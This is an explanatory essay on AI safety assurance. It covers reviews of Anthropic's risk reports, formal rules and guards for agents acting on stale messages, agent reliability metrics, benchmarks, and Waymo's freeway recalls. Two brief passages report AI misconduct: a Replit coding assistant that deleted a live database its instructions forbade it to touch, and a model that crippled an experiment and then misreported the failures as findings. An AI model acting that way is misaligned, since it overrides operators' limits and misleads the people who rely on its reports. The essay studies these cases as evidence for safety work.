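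This is consistent because the reviewers reached the conclusion for different reasons. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If good alignment keeps the risk low, the risk may stay low in a more capable model trained the same way, whereas limited capability becomes a weaker reason to expect low risk as models improve.

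Jurkovic and colleagues' most serious criticism is that they were not confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would have reached much the same verdict about more dangerous models, its verdict is little evidence that these ones are safe. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

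In Anthropic's defence, ruling out misalignment is harder than showing that risk is low, and the company allowed for some misalignment by arguing that safeguards would probably contain it. The review was also fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments. Still, readers must partly trust that a harsher review would have been published.

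An earlier case shows the difference between a true conclusion and a justified one even more clearly. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a survey of people who used the model. The reviewers criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. They agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

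Nobody had that later evidence when Anthropic released the model. The release may have been safe, but the published argument didn't justify it at the time. Luck of this kind is hard to notice afterwards, because a safe release causes no accidents whether the argument for it was weak or strong.

Wider access lets reviewers examine the separate claims in more detail. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data. The reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company's assessment of current risk can therefore be correct even if it misjudges how soon it needs to prepare for greater risk.

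All of these reviews depended on experts' judgement at the crucial point. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is normal. AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step towards that structure because a reviewer can say which one fails, but claims worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely" are still hard to refute.

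### When a true message stops justifying an action

An assurance case covers a system over months of use, but an AI agent must also decide many times an hour whether something it has been told is good enough to act on. As with an assurance case, the agent can go wrong by relying on a statement that is true but doesn't justify the action. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives formal rules for these decisions. Its title, "This is not a pipe", is the caption in René Magritte's painting of a pipe. Similarly, a message that a form is ready is neither the ready form nor permission to send it.

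In the main example, an agent helps a woman called Oma to renew her British passport. The agent checks a draft of her application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent's context, the collection of messages it works from, still contains the record of the successful check. That record is still true of the draft the agent checked, but it is not a reason to submit the edited draft.

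Alglave and Cousot analyse the problem with three knowledge bases, each consisting of some facts and the rules for drawing conclusions from them.

| Knowledge base | What it contains | In the passport example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, *K*_U | What the application's designers accept as true of the domain | The real requirements for a renewal, and which of them each draft meets |
| Source-derived, *K*_S | Facts extracted from documents, files and tool results, with their consequences | What the app read from the official guidance, the photograph and the form |
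| Effective, *K*_E | Messages selected for the agent's context, with whatever follows from them | "Picture check passed", "form check passed" |

The running agent need not have access to *K*_U, which is the standard for judging it. The source-derived base may be wrong or out of date, and the effective base may contain anything that entered the context, including mistakes.

Each base can justify a statement, its negation, both or neither. If it justifies both, the base contradicts itself on that point. If it justifies neither, the answer is unknown, which Alglave and Cousot distinguish from "no". They write *K* ⊢⁺ *c* when the base *K* justifies *c* but not its negation.

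A message *m* stands for a source item *s*, which may cover several claims that the system's records can't tell apart. The system uses the message to assert one of them, *c*. This is a reliable claim if the following all hold:

*K*_E ⊢⁺ *m*,  *K*_S ⊢⁺ *s*,  *K*_U ⊢⁺ *c*,  and *s* supports *c*

In words, the message is available in the context and nothing there contradicts it, the sources back it up, the claim is correct by the accepted standard, and the sources support this particular claim, not just a similar one.

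The worked version of the example has two drafts, *d*₀ and *d*₁. A draft is ready if its picture is acceptable, its form is complete and Oma has confirmed it. All three hold for *d*₀, so "*d*₀ is ready" passes every test and is a reliable claim. Alglave and Cousot then give the agent a deliberately faulty rule, which ignores the draft number and lets the agent conclude from the checks on *d*₀ that *d*₁ is ready too. The effective base now justifies the message about *d*₁, and an agent that consulted only its own context would accept it. The result under the other two bases is "unknown", because nobody has checked *d*₁, so the claim is an unsupported assertion.

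An agent can also make the mistake without any false claim. It may keep the old message, correctly understand it as a statement about *d*₀, and then submit *d*₁. Every claim involved is reliable, but the action isn't justified. Alglave and Cousot therefore treat justified reliance as a separate and stricter condition, which applies to the step that the agent proposes to take. Their acceptance check has four parts:

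- **Claim.** The claims that the step needs must be reliable. Here, the draft that the agent will submit must be ready.
- **Evidence.** The evidence must be current. The readiness check must concern this draft, and no later edit may have invalidated it.
- **Authority.** Someone entitled to do so must have permitted the step. A passed readiness check can't stand in for Oma's permission to submit.
- **Proposed change.** The change that the agent is about to make in the world must itself be acceptable.

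The agent can't carry out the evidence check from its context alone, because context space is limited and agents often summarise or drop older messages. The confirmation might remain while the record of Oma's edit is lost. Alglave and Cousot require the check to use the trace, a full record of events in time order. The trace can still be out of date, since something may change in the world before any part of the system observes it.

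The refund agent faces the same danger. At 10:00 it looks up an order and finds that the shop owes the customer £40. At 10:05 a member of staff refunds the customer by phone. If the agent pays at 10:10 based on its earlier lookup, the customer receives the money twice, even though everything in the agent's context was true when it arrived. To prevent this, the payment software has to check the list of refunds at the moment of payment; a larger context wouldn't help.

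Summaries can also create unjustified conclusions. In another version of the passport example, the app stores "we have a picture" and "we have checked the picture" as the single status "picture present". Under one rule, seeing a picture gives the app a candidate, and under another, a checked picture is usable. Once the two statuses merge, the result of the first rule meets the condition of the second, so any picture appears usable. Alglave and Cousot proved that, for a given set of rules and a list of questions whose answers must stay exact, there is a single safe way to merge statuses that leaves the fewest. Finding it is quick if every rule has one premise. With two premises, even deciding whether a particular merge is safe is coNP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.

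### What a guard has to be able to see

A guard could enforce the acceptance check. Alglave and Cousot show that the agent's actions will obey the application's policy if three conditions hold: the guard lets through only steps that pass the check, the policy allows every step that passes, and the records of events match what happened. The guard controls only the system's own actions, so it can't stop Oma from editing her form at the wrong time.

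A guard also has to base its decisions on what it observes, and different states of the world may produce the same observations. For example, a refund guard that has access to the order and the card but not to earlier refunds can't distinguish a first refund from a repeat.

| State of the world (invented) | What the guard sees | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| No refund so far | £40 order, customer's own card | Pay |
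| Staff have already refunded the order | £40 order, customer's own card | Refuse |
| The agent has chosen a stranger's card | £40 order, different card | Refuse |

The guard can't distinguish the first two rows. Paying in both gives some customers two refunds, while refusing in both blocks honest claims. A sound guard, meaning one that never accepts a step it should refuse, has to refuse both. Alglave and Cousot prove that, in general, a guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases if and only if any two states of the world it can't distinguish require the same decision. When that condition fails, the best sound guard accepts a step only if the step would be acceptable in every state that fits the guard's observations.

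Better reasoning inside the guard can't solve this, so the shop has to give it more information. With access to the list of refunds, the guard could tell the first two rows apart. Finding the smallest sufficient set of information sources is NP-complete, so it may be slow when there are many to choose from, but a shop with half a dozen databases can try every combination. Under a related theorem, any reason the guard gives for refusing must be true in every state that fits its observations. Without the list of refunds, the guard may therefore tell the customer that it can't confirm the refund is due, but not that the shop has already paid it.

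The proofs assume that the application's designers have supplied the accepted knowledge of the domain, or reliable upper and lower limits on it. The designers must also decide what each message stands for, which claims the system asserts with it, when a source supports a claim, how the agent selects its context, who may authorise what, and which actions the policy allows. The theorem about guards also requires a list of possible states of the world. Alglave and Cousot encoded their theorems in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, but a proof checker cannot verify that the designers have understood the passport rules.

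Most of this seems feasible for a passport application, because the government publishes the requirements and the form has a fixed set of fields. It is also feasible for refunding a known order. It is much harder when a customer writes "please sort out my order", because the designers would first have to specify what the message means. Under these rules, an agent must not act if it can't tell whether one of the conditions holds. This is safe in a narrow sense, but an agent doing open-ended work might spend much of its time asking people for help.

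Each of these inputs becomes a claim that needs evidence in the shop's assurance case, including the claim that the list of possible states is complete. That evidence can also become outdated. Suppose the shop starts accepting returns at a partner's counter, where staff pay refunds in cash and record them in a different database. The theorem still holds for the old list of states, and the guard still checks the old list of refunds every time, but it will approve a second refund for anyone already refunded at the counter.

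## Matching an AI agent's measured reliability to its role

A company selling the invented refund agent would probably advertise its 98% accuracy, the share of requests it handles correctly. The shop can't decide what job to give the agent from that figure alone. The agent might get the same 2% of requests wrong every time, or a different 2% on each attempt. It might express doubt about those requests or report high confidence in all of them. The errors might cost a few pence each or reveal customers' addresses.

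Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these properties separately. They were responding to public failures by agents that had seemed capable in tests, including a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. They group twelve measures under four headings:

| Dimension | Question | What they measure |
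|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, with changed data formats and with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
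| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

Rabanser and colleagues call the whole group "reliability", which is only one attribute of dependability in the 2004 taxonomy. They acknowledge the overlap, and leave out availability and maintainability because these depend mostly on the infrastructure that runs the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the study used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and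 paraphrased each instruction in five ways. Agents rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

### Failures that repeat

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is based on the variance of a success-or-failure result, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. The variance is largest, at ¼, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by ¼ and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, consistency is 0.64, and the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An agent that always fails scores 1 because its outcomes never vary, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

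Two agents with the same accuracy can differ a great deal:

| Invented agents | Right 90% of the time on every task | Always right on 90% of tasks, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Chance of five successes in a row on a random task | 59% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over three runs | 97.2% | 90% |

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the second agent because its developers can find the tasks it fails and fix the failures or give those tasks to someone else. Inconsistency can also be unfair, since two customers with identical claims may get different answers.

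But as the last row shows, repeating the work can remove many random errors. The shop could have the first agent calculate each refund three times and pay the amount that at least two runs produce. Voting doesn't help with the second agent, because its errors are consistent. It also works only for steps that the shop can delay until the runs finish, so it can't correct a message that the agent has already sent. Consistent failure is better than random failure if the shop can find the failing requests before customers do, and worse if it can't.

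The published consistency scores are probably too high. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will often succeed in all five and look perfectly consistent. Its measured score therefore averages about 0.71 instead of 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where they could, and they warn that users who need it for better accuracy may see less consistency.

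### Failures that an agent can foresee

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it is 80% confident. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. If the refund agent reported 98% confidence on every request, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the shop could not tell from its confidence which 200 requests a month to check.

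Rabanser and colleagues summarise predictability with the Brier score, which they define as 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score rises with both calibration and discrimination, but when accuracy is high it can be excellent even if confidence is uninformative. An agent that succeeds on 98% of requests and always reports 98% confidence would score 0.98 out of 1. A shop that wants to use confidence to choose which requests to check should therefore measure discrimination separately.

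An agent that can predict which requests it is likely to get wrong can pass them to staff, which has the same effect as a checker with some coverage. Suppose again that all of the refund agent's errors come from the hardest 10% of requests. If it recognises 80% of those requests and passes them on, and severe errors are spread evenly among them, customers receive 38 minor errors and two severe ones a month. The minor errors are within the shop's limit of 100, but the severe ones are twice the limit of one. To meet both limits, the agent would have to recognise at least 90% of the hardest requests. A discrimination score doesn't show whether it does, because the score counts every failure equally and the agent may be most confident in its worst mistakes.

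Air Canada's chatbot shows the danger of a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. It told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. The airline refused the refund and argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

### Why safety stays out of the average

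For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the harm when it does:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

They give harm of low severity a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. If wrong amounts count as low severity, and payments or data sent to strangers count as high, the refund agent's average severity is (190 × 0.25 + 10 × 1)/200, or 0.2875. Its safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.2875, or about 0.994.

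Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but report safety separately. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts of the average, a drop in its score from 1 to 0.99 would lower the average by only 0.0025, and a 0.01 gain in consistency would cancel that drop. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating any loss of safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

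That is right, but the safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. Another refund agent that made 230 minor errors a month and no severe ones would also score 0.994, because one severe error counts the same as four minor ones. Few shops would consider the two agents equally safe. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity avoids the problem.

### Small gains over two years

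Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

Some of the results behind the average differ greatly. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke far fewer rules, but agents still often failed tasks that they had completed on another run. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats, yet many did worse when someone merely reworded the instruction. The most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

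Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The measure may also explain part of this, since a weak model that fails the same hard tasks every time gets a high consistency score.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that even better models will need separate measures of reliability unless they are perfectly accurate, because two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. An agent that is always right is also consistent and can safely be certain of everything, but agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep making harder benchmarks, which would keep scores below 100%.

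The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply admits. An agent with average accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy but 0.92 at 98%, so a very accurate agent can't be very inconsistent. High accuracy guarantees much less about safety. An agent that is right 98% of the time could still make only severe errors, and the shop's limit for severe errors is 0.01%. The shop needs to know how far the agent's performance is from that limit, however close to perfect its benchmark scores are.

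### Newer models on easy questions

The newest model in that study came out in May 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these later models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task. Every model answered each question six times, without tools.

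Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, which makes 16 successes in a row. If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, so one mistake reduces the chance to a third. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the score for the family.

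The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

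These failures would be hard to foresee, even the ones that repeat. A model that failed one version of a task was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. A tester who tried a different version would probably have missed the problem, and so would a shop that used a second model as a checker.

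The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the results are less relevant to an agent that mostly reads text. Individuals working without tools answered 91% of the original versions correctly, less than the best models scored on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people could answer all four versions correctly four times each.

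Consistency on such questions is also improving quickly. On the strict measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. These results don't overturn the finding of small gains, which came from longer tasks with tools, but they are a good reason to repeat that study on current models.

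### Real work and long tasks

Most jobs require more than short answers. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standard Epoch applies to its own staff. In October the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

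By November, newer models had still not met the standard. All six that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* fell short, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. One of the six, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score on Humanity's First Exam, so consistent answers to simple questions don't guarantee acceptable work.

METR measures how long a task an agent can handle using a 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that METR estimated this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to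 challenge the model.

A 50% success rate is far too low for most unattended work, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for the older model GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR's original method assumes that success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length increases. Extending GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute.

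Such an extension is only a rough illustration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. The ratio between a model's 80% and 50% horizons may therefore vary widely across the range, and GPT-5's ratio may not apply to newer models. The horizon also doesn't distinguish between a model that always completes the same half of the tasks of a given length and one that completes each of them half the time.

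METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the improvement is uneven. When models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a job that depends on judgement.

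### One agent in four roles

A role consists of a task, the agent's powers, its setting and the checks around it. The same refund agent can be acceptable in one role and unacceptable in another.

| Role | What can prevent harm | Verdict on the invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts refunds for a clerk to approve | The clerk | Acceptable if the clerk catches at least 47% of minor errors and 90% of severe ones |
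| Pays small refunds within a cap | Code that limits the amount and the card | Safer with money, but it still discloses data |
| Handles every request unattended | Nothing outside the agent | Unacceptable for both minor and severe errors |
| Takes steps that nobody can undo | Only a check or a delay before the step | Unacceptable without one |

For drafting, the shop also has to ask whether the agent saves any work. If staff redo every draft that they find to be wrong, using the agent saves time when

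*p* > time to check a draft ÷ time to do the task from scratch

where *p* is the share of drafts that are right. If checking a refund takes one minute and processing it by hand takes four, an agent that was right only a little more than a quarter of the time would save some work. At 98%, the average request takes staff about 1.1 minutes. A modest success rate can therefore be enough for drafting, as long as checking is quick and the clerk stays attentive. Neither is certain for a research plan, which may take an expert nearly as long to check as to write.

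A cap limits how much harm one action can do. Suppose the shop lets the agent pay up to £50, only to the customer's original card, and sends larger claims to staff. Of the agent's ten severe errors a month, say six are misdirected payments and four are disclosures of personal data. The card restriction prevents all six misdirected payments, but the remaining disclosures are still four times the limit for severe failures. The cap also does little about the 190 slightly wrong refunds. A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total either, since 10,000 wrong payments of £50 would cost £500,000. The shop also needs a daily limit, in case an update makes the agent approve everything.

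If the agent acts unattended, its own error rates have to meet the shop's limits, and both rates are too high. The shop could still leave it unattended on a narrower task. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The shop might similarly find that the agent makes no errors on full refunds for a single item, and give it only those.

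When a step can't be undone, no number of correct results makes up for a wrong one. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. The simplest remedy is often to make the step reversible. If the refund agent may close accounts, the shop can keep the data for 30 days before deleting it. The shop can't take back a message that contains another customer's address, so it needs to check messages before they are sent or use an agent with no access to other customers' records.

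### Whether requirements should rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews an assistant's work can catch its mistakes, but an unattended agent's output takes effect without review. In their view, an agent that completes nine tasks in ten but fails unpredictably can help a person who checks its work but should not act alone.

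The recommendation gives no numbers, but the formula for dependence can supply them. If reviewers or other safeguards catch a share *c* of severe errors and the limit is *L*, the agent's own rate of severe errors can be at most

*L*/(1 − *c*)

With the shop's limit of 0.01%, an agent may make severe errors on up to 0.2% of requests if it works under the attentive clerk, who catches 95% of those errors. The maximum falls to 0.025% under the clerk who has got used to the agent and catches 60%, and to 0.01% if the agent works unattended. The invented agent's rate is 0.1%, so it qualifies only for work under the attentive clerk.

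This supports the recommendation but shows that a person's presence isn't enough to justify lower requirements. The clerk approves every refund in both supervised arrangements, yet the requirement in one is eight times stricter than in the other. An organisation that classified agents only as "supervised" or "autonomous" would miss this difference. An agent's role can also change over time. Rabanser and colleagues cite coding assistants as tools that succeeded because people review their output, but many users of coding agents now let them run commands without approval.

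The harm an agent's errors could cause is another reason, besides autonomy, to demand more reliability. An unattended agent that labels incoming emails can make many mistakes without much harm if staff can search the whole inbox. A supervised agent that recommends drug doses needs to be far more reliable, because one error that the doctor misses may kill someone. The limit *L* should reflect the harm, while *c* should reflect the supervision. A rule based on autonomy alone accounts only for supervision, so it could be too strict for the email agent and too lenient for the medical one.

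A higher score is not always better. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be very consistent but not very useful. They suggest that organisations choose and weight the measures for each use, and set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to live work. This is sensible if the organisation chooses the weights before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could give more weight to whatever its preferred agent does well.

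### What benchmark results omit

Even a perfect benchmark result would not show that the refund agent meets the shop's limits. Suppose it completed all 26 airline tasks in all five runs without breaking a rule. Repeating a task gives little information about other tasks, so this is closer to 26 independent trials than to 130. At 95% confidence, 26 successes show only that the failure rate on similar tasks is below about 11%, which is roughly a thousand times the shop's limit for severe failures.

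The tasks may also differ from the shop's. The classical definition of reliability is the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition requires a clear account of what counts as failure, a known mix of demands and specified operating conditions, which AI agents generally lack. They therefore offer their measures as a practical substitute until researchers can supply these.

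This is a fair account of the difficulty for a general assistant, but a shop that gives an agent a narrow role can supply much of what is missing and so estimate a failure rate for its own service. That estimate would also cover things the benchmarks leave out, such as the shop's guard, clerks and software around the model. Rabanser and colleagues used only one such set of software for each benchmark and caution that another might give quite different results.

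The shop could borrow their methods. It might take 500 past requests, run the agent on each one five times with payments switched off, reword the customers' messages and interrupt the connection to the order database. Staff could then compare the results with the correct refunds and review every severe error separately. They should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the shop changes its refund policy. But the shop can't learn from old requests how customers will respond to the agent's messages. A customer who receives a confusing reply may write back with a question that isn't in the shop's records, and the shop will need a supervised trial to see how the agent handles it.

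## Driverless taxis as a worked case

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. On 11 November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets. Repeating the steps used for the refund agent, this time with real figures, helps explain how one system can be acceptable in one role and unacceptable in another.

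### The service and its role

The function of a Waymo taxi is to take passengers where they ask to go, within traffic law and without injuring anyone. The car drives without a person approving each manoeuvre. When it encounters a confusing situation, it can request more information from remote staff, though Waymo maintains that the car remains autonomous.

The setting of the role is called the operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which the manufacturer has designed the car to drive itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025) proposed rules under which a manufacturer must identify this domain when it applies for a permit and certify that the car cannot drive itself anywhere else. A permit therefore covers a car in a particular role. Waymo's domain included freeways in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix,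 Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

### How the cars have failed

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger on such a ride that week who "felt utterly helpless" as the car sped past construction trucks with police behind it. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed the trips on 25 June.

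According to the recall report, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The two causes may have acted together. In the 2004 vocabulary these are faults, the resulting plan to drive between the cones is an error, and the service failure occurs when the car enters the closed lane. If the car still delivers its passenger to the right address, it completes the task without complying with policy.

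Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make this mistake in the same area on the same day. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. This is common-mode failure across a fleet, so the seven entries are not independent evidence of how often the software goes wrong.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the June update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three apparently involved the cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. (Potter dates both events a few days earlier.)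 Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

The cars have also failed on city streets. In December 2025 Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its lights were flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, and that federal investigators are now examining whether the remedy failed. They are also investigating a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

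Another November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. An officer who is hidden can look the same to a car's sensors as one who has left, but it is safe to go only if the officer has left. The refund guard had the same difficulty when it couldn't see earlier refunds. Waymo completed a software update for the problem in its cars on 6 November.

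### Who depends on the cars

Many of the people who depend on Waymo's cars never ride in one, and they differ greatly in how well they can protect themselves.

| Who depends on the cars | What helps if a car fails | Who accepts the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | Remote staff, but riders cannot take over the driving | Riders, by booking, and regulators on their behalf |
| Other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | They can sometimes brake or get out of the way | The DMV, on their behalf |
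| Construction workers in a closed lane | Very little once a car has passed the cones | The DMV, on their behalf |
| Police and ambulance crews | They can contact the company or block the car | The DMV, on their behalf |

Riders have a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2026, the commission ruled on an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted as it expanded (CPUC, 2026). Riders also benefit from the trip and can take another taxi. Construction workers do not benefit from the car that enters their lane and cannot refuse it, so their acceptance is entirely the DMV's decision.

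The state has added some protection for emergency crews. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that cars must leave an area that emergency officials have closed to them. Both measures raise coverage when there is time to use them. But a car at 65 miles an hour travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a phone call won't protect someone already in its path.

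### Three tests for "safe enough"

Waymo defines its limit as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also how ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, defines safety. Before releasing a software version, the company compares it with acceptance criteria for different hazards and sets out the argument in a safety case. This test can address a single hazard, such as closed lanes, no matter how well the car does elsewhere. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what is unreasonable, and here the developer decides first. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes draft California rules that would require manufacturers to submit their safety cases and let the DMV consult outside experts about them.

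A simpler test is whether the cars crash less often than human drivers do on average. Anyone with good data can use it to judge whether replacing human driving with Waymo's reduces harm. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported that Waymo had beaten the human standard, but called that standard "way too low".

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall because of them. Nobody knows exactly how often these drivers crash, because official mileage figures don't separate them from other drivers. If they crashed half as often as the average driver, a car with 82% fewer crashes than average would still have 64% fewer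 than they do. To match the car, they would have to crash only 18% as often as average.

The British wording can also apply to conduct. A careful and competent driver doesn't drive at speed through a line of cones, and one who did so by mistake wouldn't keep doing it. On this reading, a fleet could crash less often than careful drivers and still fall short of their standard in particular situations. The Act doesn't specify how much weight regulators should give each reading, so much will depend on the principles and how officials apply them.

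### Injuries on city streets

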